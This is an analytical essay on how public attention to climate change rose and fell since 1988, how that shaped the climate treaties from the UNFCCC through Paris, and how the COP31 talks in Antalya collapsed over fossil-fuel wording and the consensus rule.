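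Climate change has had three such peaks. The first began in 1988, when a hot, dry American summer and Hansen's Senate testimony put the greenhouse effect on front pages. The British figure reached 35% in July 1989, when Heathrow recorded its highest temperature since 1976, according to Ipsos' *Public concern about climate change and pollution doubles to a near-record level* (2021). The sociologist Allan Mazur found that American news coverage of global environmental problems grew rapidly between 1987 and 1990 and then fell. Worry in the United States was still 35% in April 1991 but had fallen to 24% when Gallup next asked, in October 1997.

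The second peak came after Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) and the IPCC's 2007 report. American worry rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007, then fell to 25% by 2011. In an interview quoted in Solving for Pattern's *Robert Brulle* (2013), the sociologist Robert Brulle said media coverage followed a similar pattern, peaking in 2007 and 2008 and returning to about its 2002 level by 2012.

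The third peak built up in 2018 and 2019, and coverage reached its maximum in 2021. *Media shied away from climate coverage in 2025 despite increased reader interest* (2026) reports that the Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO), a research group that counts news stories around the world, found 38% less coverage in 2025 than in 2021. MeCCO's *It reads like satire* (2026) adds that newspaper coverage in the first half of 2026 was almost 32% lower than in the same months of 2025. If the rest of the year is similar, coverage in 2026 will be less than half its 2021 level. Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* (2026) cites a database of American news in which the share of content that mentioned climate change fell from 3.4% in October 2021 to just under 1% in January 2026. British salience fell from 40% to 7% over about the same period.

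Downs's cycle describes media coverage and salience fairly well, but not American worry after 2017, which has stayed near its record while coverage collapsed. American worry also peaked in 2000, following no obvious alarm. Because Downs did not specify how long each stage should last, almost any rise and fall will fit his cycle.

Downs's explanation for the declines is also open to question. He thought people lose interest once they see what a solution would cost, but each of the three declines also coincided with economic trouble: the recession of the early 1990s, the financial crisis of 2008, and the inflation that followed the pandemic. Kenny (2022), in *The changing prioritization of environmental protection in Britain*, combined polls from 1982 to 2019 and found that the priority people gave to the environment largely followed the economy and major environmental events. Matthew Kahn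 and Matthew Kotchen had similarly found in 2010 that when an American state's unemployment rate rose, its residents searched Google less often for "global warming" and more often for "unemployment". This comparison between states is more convincing than the national trend because residents of every state were hearing the same national debate about what climate policy would cost.

### Political leaders, weather and protest

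*Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) is the most cited attempt to separate the causes of changes in public concern. It combined 74 American surveys into a quarterly index of concern from 2002 to 2010 and compared the index with extreme weather, the publication of scientific information, media coverage, campaigning by both sides, and what political leaders said and did. Political leaders and the economy had the largest effects. Concern rose when Democrats in Congress made statements in favour of action and fell when Republicans voted against environmental bills. Media coverage also affected concern, but it largely followed what politicians did and the state of the economy. Scientific information had a minimal effect, and extreme weather had none.

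Nine years of quarterly data give only 36 observations, which is few for testing this many causes. Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins report that when they adjusted for concern in the previous quarter, none of the causes had a statistically significant effect. They give technical reasons for leaving that adjustment out, but the result suggests the findings are fragile. Politicians may also talk about climate change more when they notice that voters already care.

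Long-term polling supports the view that political leaders influence public opinion on climate change more than scientific findings do. Between 1989 and 2015, while the IPCC became almost certain that people were warming the climate, the share of Americans who worried a great deal went from 35% to 32%. Gallup found that between 2001 and 2026, the share who attributed the warming mainly to human activities fell from 52% to 28% among Republicans and rose from 72% to 90% among Democrats. Supporters of both parties had access to the same science, so the difference is more likely due to what their leaders told them and to organised campaigns to spread doubt. Some of the gap may also come from people changing parties.

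The evidence on weather is less clear. *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern*, a later study by Carmichael and Brulle covering 2001 to 2013, found that weather did influence concern. Gallup notes that in 2012, 2016 and 2017, the three years when most Americans reported an unusually warm winter, worry was at least five points higher than a year earlier. But the largest of these rises, in 2017, came just after Donald Trump became president, which gave Democrats another reason to worry.

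Peter Howe and colleagues reviewed 73 papers on whether local weather affects climate opinion in *How Will Climate Change Shape Climate Opinion?* (2019). They found mixed evidence, with some support for a weak effect of local temperature and extreme events. Many studies rely on people's own reports of the weather, which is a problem because people who believe in climate change are more likely to remember a summer as hot. David Konisky, Llewelyn Hughes and Charles Kaylor avoided this problem in *Extreme Weather Events and Climate Change Concern* (2016) by matching American survey answers with official records of storms, floods and heat near each person's home. Recent events raised concern modestly, but events further in the past had no effect.

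Polls from 2026 show that a rise in public concern can fade quickly. During a 37-day heatwave in Britain, the share of people who named the environment as an issue without prompting rose by five points in a month to 13%, compared with 42% for immigration, according to Ipsos' *Immigration remains Britain's biggest issue* (2026). In Germany, the share who were very concerned about climate change rose from 27% in April to 40% in August and then fell to 31%, as UA.News' *YouGov* reports. In France, that share rose from 28% to 42%, and overall concern had not fallen a month later.

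Protest also seems to have a small effect. The Swedish schoolgirl Greta Thunberg began her strike outside parliament in August 2018, and by September 2019 several million people were joining strikes around the world. The British salience figure rose six points the following month, but other protest groups were active in London then, so the timing alone does not show what caused the rise.

Two German studies offer better evidence. Johannes Brehm and Henri Gruhl, in *Increase in Concerns about Climate Change Following Climate Strikes and Civil Disobedience in Germany* (2024), compared people who happened to answer a survey just before a protest with people who answered just after. Concern was 1.2 percentage points higher after the protests. In *The Power of Youth* (2022), Marc Fabel and colleagues used mobile phone data to estimate how many people from each area had joined the strikes. The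 Green Party gained more votes where participation was higher, even though most of the strikers were too young to vote. The researchers think this is partly because children changed their parents' minds. This is probably the more important finding, because votes matter more to a government than a small change in concern.

### Did attention come before the agreements?

If public attention had pushed governments into climate agreements, each agreement should have followed a rise in attention. The American figures show this clearly only for the first:

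| Conference or treaty | Worried a great deal in Gallup's last poll before it | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| UNFCCC, May 1992 | 35% (April 1991) | As high as in 1989 |
| Kyoto, December 1997 | 24% (October 1997) | The lowest figure in the series |
| Copenhagen, December 2009 | 34% (March 2009) | Down from 41% in 2007 |
| Paris, December 2015 | 32% (March 2015) | Up from 25% in 2011 |

Public attention probably helped bring about the 1992 convention. In August 1988, while campaigning for president, George H. W. Bush promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". As president he joined the talks, but his negotiators kept binding targets out of the text. Public attention was high enough to make him promise action, but he could still limit what he committed to.

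Governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, when American worry about climate change was at its lowest. The Clinton administration signed it anyway, but the low level of worry meant that senators ran little risk in voting for the Byrd–Hagel resolution that summer. The Copenhagen conference came after the second peak in public attention. More than a hundred heads of state and government attended, which suggests they thought their voters were watching, but they failed to agree on a treaty. The Paris Agreement came during a lull. Governments had opened the negotiations for it in December 2011, when American worry was close to its lowest level and few people in Britain named the environment as an important issue.

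In 1992, during the first peak in public attention, governments set up the process that later produced both Kyoto and Paris, and they kept it going when the public had lost interest. Downs expected institutions created in a period of enthusiasm to last in this way. They can sustain negotiations through years of low attention, but they cannot supply the votes needed to ratify a treaty.

Public attention sometimes followed the negotiations. In Britain, the salience of climate change rose 16 points in one month, during the Glasgow conference of November 2021. Gallup suggested that Americans' high levels of worry in 1999 and 2000 could have been related to Kyoto. Journalists can report on a conference more easily than on a slow rise in temperature because a conference has a date, a location and an argument to cover.

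National laws seem to match peaks in public concern better than treaties do. Britain passed its Climate Change Act in 2008 and made net zero by 2050 a legal target in June 2019. In September 2019, on the day of one of the largest school strikes, the German government agreed to put a carbon price on heating and transport fuels. In the United States, the House passed the Waxman–Markey bill in June 2009, but Senate leaders gave up on climate legislation in July 2010, after worry had fallen to 28% and unemployment had risen to nearly 10%. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), by Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood, found a similar pattern in changes to American federal agencies, where most activity on an issue came when public concern was at its peak or just afterwards.

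A government can pass a law within a year or two, while attention lasts. Each of the climate treaties took more than three years to negotiate and bring into force, long enough for the public to lose interest. But four agreements are a small sample, and nearly all the polls here come from two countries. Attention may have followed a different course in Germany or Japan, whose governments also had to agree.

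### Why widespread support puts little pressure on governments

A politician who wants to be re-elected has to consider how many voters will change sides over a policy, as well as how many approve of it. Suppose that 60% of voters support a higher fuel tax and 40% oppose it. If 2% of the electorate would switch to the government because of the tax and 5% would switch away, the government loses three percentage points by doing what the majority wants. Voters who pay the tax notice it every time they fill up, while its supporters will probably vote on the economy or healthcare.

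In late 2018, as public attention to climate change was rising, the French government planned to raise its fuel tax again. Drivers in yellow safety vests blocked roads across the country, and the government dropped the increase in December. Many protesters objected less to climate policy than to paying for it while taxes on the wealthy fell. For other governments, the episode was a warning about how people react to the cost of cutting emissions.

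Public support is strongest for climate policies that cost people little. YouGov surveyed 8,891 adults in six European countries before COP31, according to Diário de Notícias' *Sondagem indica que europeus querem combater alterações climáticas*. Between 65% and 83% in each country were concerned about climate change, UA.News reports. Respondents favoured planting trees, subsidising energy efficiency and taxing large polluters, but generally opposed higher fuel taxes, taxes on air tickets and a ban on new petrol and diesel cars. In an Ipsos survey of 31 countries, an average of 59% thought their country should do more about climate change. Half supported keeping energy prices low even if emissions rose, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Sete em cada dez brasileiros avaliam que o país deveria fazer mais* (2026).

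Chakelian (2026) observes in *Heatwaves make a majority of Brits more fearful for the future* that climate change has slipped down every British party's list of priorities because voters worry far more about money, immigration and healthcare. Low public attention does not stop a government that already wants to act, and it can even help, because opponents may not be paying attention either. But a government that would rather wait has little to fear from voters who agree with climate policy but vote on other issues.

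### How far people underestimate one another

People may also hold back because they think they are in a minority. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024), in *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action*, surveyed people in 125 countries that together produce 96% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. They interviewed 129,902 people aged 15 or over, usually about 1,000 per country, by telephone in rich countries and face to face in poor ones (*Global survey shows broad majority of global population supports climate action*, 2024). Of those surveyed, 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, and 89% wanted their government to do more.

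Andre and colleagues also asked people how many others in their country would be willing to give the 1%. The average guess was 43%, which is 26 percentage points too low. Our World in Data notes that people underestimated the true share in every country surveyed. Many people are more willing to contribute when they expect others to, like the countries in an assurance game. If they think most others would refuse, they have less reason to contribute or to demand that everyone contribute.

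Saying yes to an interviewer is free, so the 69% is probably higher than the share who would really pay. The supplement to *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024) compares answers to the same question with real donations in a sample of 2,000 Americans. Those who said they would give 1% donated more to a climate charity, so the answers have some connection with behaviour. But people who guessed 43% may have been estimating how many others would actually pay, and 43% may not be too low an estimate of that.

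In an earlier experiment, Andre and colleagues told some Americans how many of their fellow citizens were trying to fight global warming, and those people then gave slightly more to a climate charity. Misjudging other people's views is less likely to explain what governments did, because politicians can read the polls, and the polls that show widespread support also show how few people base their vote on climate.

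## The move from binding targets to national pledges

Governments have little reason to accept binding limits on emissions when their voters seldom choose candidates based on climate policy. They risk less with targets they set themselves and can miss without penalty. At Copenhagen in 2009, governments failed to extend Kyoto's binding limits to more countries. In 2015 they adopted the Paris Agreement, which relies on national pledges instead.

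### Why Copenhagen failed

Negotiators came to Copenhagen with two sets of talks to finish, one on new Kyoto limits for industrialised countries and one on a wider agreement that would include the United States and the large developing countries. Each depended on the other. Developing countries wanted a second round of Kyoto limits, but Japan, Russia and Canada did not want them while the United States and China had none. The United States had ruled out joining Kyoto. China had become the largest emitter of carbon dioxide a few years earlier, overtaking the United States, but would not accept a binding limit because rich countries had caused most of the warming so far.

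President Obama had little to offer because the House had passed the Waxman–Markey bill but the Senate had not. He proposed the bill's target of cutting emissions to about 17% below the 2005 level by 2020, and tied it to the law he hoped Congress would pass. The target was only about 4% below the 1990 level, whereas at Kyoto the United States had accepted a 7% cut from that level with an earlier deadline.

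The way leaders reached their deal made it harder to adopt. On the second day the Guardian published a leaked draft by the Danish hosts, which many developing countries took as a plan to abandon Kyoto. On the last evening Obama settled the main terms with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa, and announced a deal before most delegations had seen it. When the text reached the full conference, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua, Sudan, Tuvalu and Venezuela were among those that objected, partly because so few countries had written it, so the conference could only take note of it.

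Much of the Paris design was already in the Copenhagen Accord. Leaders recognised a 2°C limit on warming. Rich countries promised developing countries about $30 billion for 2010 to 2012 and set a goal of $100 billion a year by 2020. Each country would write its own target or list of actions into an annex by the end of January 2010. China promised to cut its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45% between 2005 and 2020. More than 80 countries made pledges within about a year, and the Cancún conference brought the pledges into the UN process in 2010.

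The idea was nearly 20 years old by then. Japan had proposed it as "pledge and review" in 1991, during the talks on the UNFCCC, and environmental groups called it "hedge and retreat".

### How the Paris Agreement works

Article 4 of the Paris Agreement requires every country to submit a climate pledge (NDC), keep one in place, and take domestic measures aimed at achieving it. A country that pledges to cut its emissions by 40%, adopts some policies and achieves 10% has not broken any obligation, but it would break one if it stopped reporting or never submitted another pledge.

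Countries choose the kind of target as well as its size. In 2015 the European Union pledged an absolute cut in emissions, India a cut in emissions per unit of economic output, and China a date by which its carbon dioxide emissions would stop rising. Letting countries choose made the agreement easier to join, but the different kinds of target make it hard to tell whether one country is doing more than another.

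Most countries must report on their emissions and progress every two years. Expert reviewers check the reports but are not allowed to judge whether a pledge is adequate. Every five years governments also hold a global stocktake, which compares their combined progress with the agreement's goals without assessing any single country. They finished the first in 2023 and had to take its results into account in their next pledges, due in 2025. The second stocktake is due in 2028 and the pledges after it in 2030. Each new pledge is supposed to go further than the last.

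A committee of 12 experts can look into a country's failure to submit a pledge or a report. It must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", so it can advise countries but not penalize them. Countries can leave the agreement by giving a year's notice after three years of membership, as they can with the UNFCCC.

### How the United States joined without a Senate vote

Two-thirds of the US Senate must approve a treaty, and Obama had no prospect of getting 67 votes. But a president can join some international agreements on his own authority if existing laws and treaties allow him to carry them out. The UNFCCC, which the Senate had approved in 1992, already required the United States to report its emissions and run a climate programme. However, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had said at the time that any later agreement with binding targets and timetables would have to come back to the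 Senate.

American negotiators could therefore accept binding duties to report and to submit pledges, but not a binding duty to meet a target. The European Union had wanted binding targets but gave way.

The final draft of 12 December 2015 nearly upset this arrangement because it stated that developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide emissions cuts. American lawyers noticed that this word would create a binding obligation, and the US Secretary of State, John Kerry, told the French hosts that he could not accept it. At the closing session, an official read out a list of technical corrections, including a change from "shall" to "should", and the conference adopted the text.

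Obama formally brought the United States into the Paris Agreement in September 2016, on the same day that China joined. He did not seek the Senate's approval, so his successor could withdraw without it.

### Why governments agreed in 2015

In November 2014 Obama and Xi Jinping announced their national targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut its emissions to 26 to 28% below the 2005 level by 2025. China would see its carbon dioxide emissions peak around 2030 and would by then get about 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources. The two countries produced roughly 40% of the world's carbon dioxide, and each had long used the other's inaction as a reason to wait.

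The wording of the Paris Agreement is good evidence that this announcement mattered. Obama and Xi had qualified the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities by adding that countries should apply it in light of their different national circumstances. That made it easier to expect more of a country as it grew richer, whichever list it had been on in 1992. Negotiators used the phrase at the Lima conference a month later and again in Paris. But the announcement cannot be why governments chose national pledges, because at the Warsaw conference in November 2013 they had already invited one another to prepare them.

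The falling cost of solar power probably made some pledges more ambitious. The price of electricity from new solar plants more than halved between 2010 and 2015, and India, which planned a huge expansion of solar power, pledged that 40% of its generating capacity would come from non-fossil sources by 2030. Cheaper panels explain the agreement itself less convincingly. New coal plants were still cheaper than solar in much of Asia in 2015, and many governments pledged little more than they were already planning to do.

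Local air pollution explains China's position better than any other country's. After extreme smog in Beijing in January 2013, the government banned new coal-fired power stations around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, and coal use fell in 2014, according to official figures. Xi could therefore promise a peak in emissions that his government already had domestic reasons to pursue. But Indian cities had equally bad air, and India did not promise a peak. Power stations can also filter out soot without emitting less carbon dioxide.

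The best evidence that the less demanding design mattered is which countries accepted it. The United States had rejected Kyoto, Canada had left it, Japan and Russia had refused new limits, and China and India had never had any. All six were among the more than 180 countries that submitted pledges for Paris. But governments had used a similar design since Copenhagen and still needed six years to reach an agreement. It seems likely that self-chosen targets made a near-universal agreement possible, and that the American and Chinese announcement persuaded others that one was within reach. The French hosts had also learned from Copenhagen, and invited leaders to the first day of the conference instead of the last.

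### Whether wide membership is worth shallower cuts

Barrett had worked out the underlying trade-off in *Consensus Treaties* (2002). Countries can write a deep treaty that few will join or a shallow one that nearly all will join, and the shallow one sometimes achieves more. His model of ten identical countries shows why. Each member of the coalition of three cuts 3 units instead of 1, because it counts the whole benefit to the other two. Now suppose that members of a weaker treaty count only two-ninths of the benefit to the others. With ten members, each again cuts 3 units:

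| Treaty | Members | Cut by each member | Total cut | Payoff to each member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 10 | 9.5 |
| Narrow and deep | 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 |
| Broad and shallow | 10 | 3 | 30 | 25.5 |
| Full cooperation | 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 |

If one country left the shallow treaty, the other nine would cut slightly less and the leaver would still end up with 25.5, so it would gain nothing by leaving. The shallow treaty achieves 20 of the 90 extra units that full cooperation would bring, compared with 6 for the deep one.

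This result assumes that members do what they promised. Each of the ten would be better off staying in the treaty and quietly cutting only 1 unit, provided it suffered no consequences. The Paris Agreement has no penalty to prevent this.

*Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad, 2023) models how countries choose their pledges when each proposes only its own contribution and the package takes effect only if all of them accept it. If a country knew exactly how much delay the others could tolerate, it could pledge whatever suited it best, and they would accept that rather than wait. Because it does not know, it pledges a little more to reduce the risk of rejection. In the model, countries pledge smaller cuts than they would agree to if they bargained over everyone's cuts together, but more countries take part because joining requires smaller cuts. Under the Paris Agreement, governments do not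 vote on one another's later pledges, so they may have even less reason to pledge more than suits them.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the effect of review with another laboratory game in *An Experimental Investigation into "Pledge and Review" in Climate Negotiations* (2016). When players could review one another's efforts, they set higher targets and pledged more, but their contributions hardly changed.

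David Victor, a political scientist, sees less value in binding limits. He argued in *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011) that governments do not fully control their countries' emissions, which also depend on economic growth and fuel prices. A careful government will therefore accept a binding limit only if it expects to meet it anyway. It can offer more if it promises policies it controls, such as a subsidy or an efficiency standard, and revises them as it learns what works.

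Hale's theory of catalytic cooperation explains why modest pledges might grow. A government that subsidises wind farms to meet its first pledge creates companies and workers who want the subsidy to continue, and they lobby for a stronger second pledge. On this view, a treaty should be easy to join and bring governments back regularly to make new pledges, because a country that refuses to do more today may be willing in five years.

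The record of the pledges gives some support to both sides. The European Union first promised to cut its emissions to 40% below the 1990 level by 2030, and in 2020 raised this to 55%. That fits Hale's theory, although the school strikes and a new European Parliament could also explain it. Brazil kept the same percentage in its 2020 pledge but raised the baseline, which allowed it to emit more than under its earlier pledge. It faced no penalty, and a new government reversed the change in 2023.

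The idea that clean industries protect the policies that created them fits the United States less well. In 2022 Congress passed large tax credits for clean energy, and much of the resulting investment went to districts with Republican representatives. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans asked their leaders to protect the credits. In July all but two House Republicans voted for a law that ended many of the credits early. The new industries had gained political supporters, but those supporters put party loyalty first. In China, which makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels, the government wants these industries to grow.

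Voluntary pledges can be credible. In *Determining the Credibility of Commitments in International Climate Policy* (2022), Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg asked more than 800 climate policy experts how likely countries were to keep their pledges. The experts generally thought that countries with more ambitious pledges were more likely to keep them, and their confidence in a country depended heavily on the quality of its political institutions. These were only predictions, though, and they provide little evidence of how much a penalty would have improved compliance.

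### Late pledges and American withdrawals

The duty to submit new pledges is one of the few binding parts of the Paris Agreement, but most countries were late in 2025. Only 13 of the 195 members met the 10 February deadline. One was the United States, whose pledge the Biden administration had submitted in December 2024, a month before President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal. By the end of September, 64 countries had submitted pledges. China and the European Union followed in early November, just before COP30, and the total was about 120 by the end of that conference. The deadline carried no penalty and evidently did not hurry governments much, but the approach of a conference where others would ask about their pledges seems to have had some effect.

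The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, but the agreement bars countries from giving notice in their first three years as members, so he had to wait until November 2019. The withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the presidential election. The country rejoined under President Biden in February 2021. On 27 January 2025, a week after Trump returned to office, his administration gave notice again. The three years had already passed, and this withdrawal took effect a year later, on 27 January 2026. No other country had left the agreement by that date.

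Leaving the UNFCCC would be harder to undo. Trump ordered that withdrawal on 7 January 2026, but it cannot take effect before January 2027 because the UN must receive formal notice a year in advance. Only members of the UNFCCC can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a later president would have to rejoin both. Lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 vote would still be enough or whether a president would need 67 votes again.

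The United States was therefore still entitled to take part in COP31. It sent no representatives for the second year in a row, according to CBS News' *U.N. COP31 climate conference ends with no agreement*.

### COP30 and the missing words

At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, more than 80 countries supported a Brazilian proposal for a roadmap to carry out the 2023 Dubai decision on transitioning away from fossil fuels. The United Nations reported that a draft included the roadmap until the final hours. The main decision, which came out of two weeks of consultations by the Brazilian presidency (C2ES, 2026), did not mention fossil fuels. It did refer to the "United Arab Emirates Consensus", a name for the Dubai outcome. Axios' *Fractious UN climate talks end with no direct push on fossil fuels* (2025) calls this an indirect endorsement and cites Reuters on stiff resistance from Saudi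 Arabia and the rest of the Arab Group.

The opposition went beyond oil exporters. According to Dawn, France's minister blamed Saudi Arabia and Russia, but also India, a major coal producer, and "many" other emerging economies. Health Policy Watch's *COP30 ends with plans to make more plans* reports that over 100 countries declined to support Brazil's roadmaps.

The European Union was unhappy with the decision but did not block it. Supporters of the roadmap settled for a version outside the formal UN process, which Carbon Brief's *COP30* describes as a compromise by the conference's president. Colombia protested in the closing session that fossil fuels were the largest cause of warming, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025).

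### How COP31 ended without a deal

In Antalya a year later, the first draft of the cover decision called for faster action to phase out fossil fuels and an end to inefficient subsidies for them. CBS News reports that this language was gone within days. Negotiators told Reuters that Saudi Arabia insisted throughout that the text not mention fossil fuels and that it promote carbon capture, the trapping and storage of carbon dioxide from chimneys or the air. The European Union also stopped compromising. Its climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, said on the Saturday that there would be "a good deal" or "no deal", according to the Reuters story carried by MarineLink as *Saudi Arabia's Fossil Fuel Stance at Center of COP31 Collapse*.

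The Turkish and Australian presidencies brought the European Union and Saudi Arabia together for a hurried meeting that day, but neither gave way. Early on Sunday 22 November the presidencies released a final text that again referred to the Dubai outcome without naming fossil fuels and kept the passage on carbon capture. *COP31 Climate Summit That Could Not Say 'Fossil Fuels'* (Fletcher, 2026) lists the European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway, Panama, the Marshall Islands and Tuvalu among those that rejected it. Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale* adds Vanuatu and Belize.

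The EU and its allies blamed the oil exporters. Ireland's minister Darragh O'Brien, speaking for the EU, said that "some oil states" had hijacked the conference. Negotiators from several continents told Reuters that Saudi officials had regular access to the presidency while small island states struggled to get meetings. Turkey denied giving anyone preferential treatment.

Several negotiators also thought the American absence had strengthened Saudi Arabia's bargaining position. At earlier conferences the United States and China had often worked out a compromise that others could accept, as they had before Paris, but nobody took over that role in Antalya.

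Many developing countries saw the collapse differently. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, reports that many of these governments were willing to adopt the text despite its weakness on money. In this account, most poor countries found the deal acceptable, but the European Union wrecked it by threatening to walk out over fossil fuels. Several developing countries objected to putting the roadmap in a formal decision because it was a voluntary Brazilian initiative that governments had never agreed to. One accused the Europeans of hypocrisy for buying gas from Africa while calling for an end to fossil fuels. Some developing-country groups had not been consulted for days and suspected that the presidency was talking only to rich countries, while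 the island states believed the reverse.

The two sides also disagree about numbers. According to Reuters, about 130 countries supported a letter demanding that any deal mention the transition away from fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung dispute that figure and count more than 100 developing countries in groups that did not support the demand. The talks have fewer than 200 members, so the two figures cannot both be right if they describe the same demand, but they may describe different ones. The letter, as Reuters describes it, was about mentioning the transition, whereas Chatterjee and Kung write about the roadmap, and a government could want the first without the second. Groups also include countries that disagree with the group's position. Both accounts rely heavily on unnamed negotiators.

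It is also unclear how far Saudi Arabia was willing to move. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* cites sources in the Turkish presidency who said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and that the European Union then raised objections over trade. But Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the negotiations, said afterwards that Saudi Arabia had insisted the wording on fossil fuels "must be out". *The COP We Need #7* (Goodfellow, 2026) quotes Bowen's remark and also reports a defence from the head of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, who said that the text recalled the whole Dubai agreement and that oil producers were ready to accept it. These statements are compatible if Saudi Arabia accepted a reference to the Dubai agreement but not explicit wording on fossil fuels.

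The European Union had accepted much the same indirect reference in Belém. One difference in Antalya was the passage on carbon capture. Goodfellow points out that the Dubai decision listed carbon capture and the transition away from fossil fuels in adjacent paragraphs, as things countries should pursue. The Antalya draft called for billions of tonnes of carbon capture by 2035 but no longer mentioned the transition by name. The EU's declaration, summarised in Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*, objected that the text could make such technology look like a substitute for cutting emissions.

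Governments also disagreed about funding to help developing countries adapt to climate change. Developing countries wanted a $120 billion target, but the presidencies removed it from the text. Governments had agreed in Belém to triple this funding by 2035, but in Antalya they could not agree which year's figure to triple. Climate Action Network, a coalition of campaign groups, accused rich countries of obstructing the talks on money. The Indian think tank CSE, cited in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026), reports that pledges to the UN's Adaptation Fund came to about $50 million, against a target of at least $1.2 billion for 2026 to 2029. CSE also reports that Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to a separate decision on cutting emissions.

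| Text | Who opposed it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit mention of fossil fuels in the cover decision | Saudi Arabia and its allies | Dropped from later drafts |
| Final cover decision | EU, UK, Norway, Panama and several island states, among others | Not adopted |
| Decision on the work programme for cutting emissions | Saudi Arabia and Russia | Postponed to COP32 |
| Baseline for tripling adaptation money | Rich countries, according to their critics | No agreement |

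China and India did not formally oppose the final text, and both expressed disappointment at the outcome, according to Veja's *Fracasso da COP31 reacende pressão por reforma das negociações climáticas da ONU*.

### What the consensus rule did

Because the parties decide by consensus, each side in Antalya could block the other's text, and neither had much to lose by doing so. Saudi Arabia preferred no text to a new statement against fossil fuels. If the conference adopted nothing, the Dubai decision would remain in force, so the European Union could reject a weaker text without giving up what it had already won. Consensus produces compromises when both sides want a decision more than they dislike its contents, which was the case in Belém but apparently not in Antalya.

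Some of the countries that benefit from the consensus rule have helped keep it in place. Saudi Arabia and other oil producers have blocked a rule on voting since the first conference in 1995, according to Superinteressante's *Por que a COP31 terminou sem acordo?*. Papua New Guinea and Mexico have proposed amending the UNFCCC to deal with this, but the parties put their proposal on hold on the first day of COP31, as Goodfellow notes in *The COP we need* (2026). Panama called for a way to replace consensus with simple-majority voting. Bowen complained that governments "need consensus to change consensus", according to National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making*.

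If the figure of 130 countries is right, a simple-majority rule would have put fossil fuels into the text, but a three-quarters rule, which requires nearly 150, would not. Under either rule, Saudi Arabia would have remained free to produce as much oil as before. Simon Stiell, the head of the UN climate secretariat, defended consensus by pointing to the Paris Agreement, though he also wants outside advice on reform.

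At COP31 the parties also failed to agree on guidance on what an NDC should contain, so that question, which they left open in 2015, goes to COP32 in Addis Ababa in November 2027.

Some governments are working around the deadlock. In Antalya, about 80 countries signed a voluntary pledge that electricity should supply 35% of the energy the world's consumers use by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), and growing coalitions are promoting roadmaps for moving away from fossil fuels. Victor and Hale would expect willing countries to move first like this. Barrett's objection also applies, because a country can sign such a pledge and miss it without penalty.

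## What the pledges achieved and what the delay cost

The Paris pledges carry no penalty, so the best test of them is what countries have emitted since. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares emissions with the pledges every year in its Emissions Gap Report. The summary of the 2026 edition, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts world emissions in 2025 at 58.4 GtCO2e (billions of tonnes of greenhouse gases, counted as the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect). Under the UNFCCC, industrialised countries aimed to return their emissions to 1990 levels. The IPCC estimates that world emissions in 1990 were about 38 GtCO2e, so they have since risen by more than half.

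Growth in emissions has at least slowed, from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 GtCO2e, while 124 others added 7.2 GtCO2e. UNEP's figure for 2025 is about 0.1 GtCO2e lower than for 2024, but the margin of error is 5.5 GtCO2e. The fall came from land use, partly because of fewer wildfires, and fossil fuel emissions rose again. The European Commission leaves land use out of its main total, and its Joint Research Centre's *Six of the 16 major emitters reduced their emissions in 2025* (2026) reports a record high for 2025.

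Few large emitters are on course to meet their own targets. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) lists only six members of the G20 group of large economies that will probably meet their 2030 targets under current policies: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Turkey. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist at Imperial College London who contributed to the report, notes that countries on track have typically set targets that allow much higher emissions than they were heading for anyway. Victor expected careful governments to do this with binding limits, and some evidently do it with voluntary ones too.

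### Why the 2026 projections are worse

UNEP also estimates how much the world will warm by 2100 if governments do no more than they do now, if they fulfil their pledges, and if they also reach net zero by the dates they have promised. The Climate Action Tracker, run by two research institutes, makes similar estimates. Its figures are the middle of the likely outcomes, while UNEP gives the level that warming has a 66% chance of staying below.

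| Estimate | Current policies | Pledges for 2030 and 2035 met | Net-zero targets also met |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNEP, 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C | – |
| UNEP, 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C | – |
| UNEP, 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C | 2.1°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 | 2.7°C | 2.6°C | 1.9°C |

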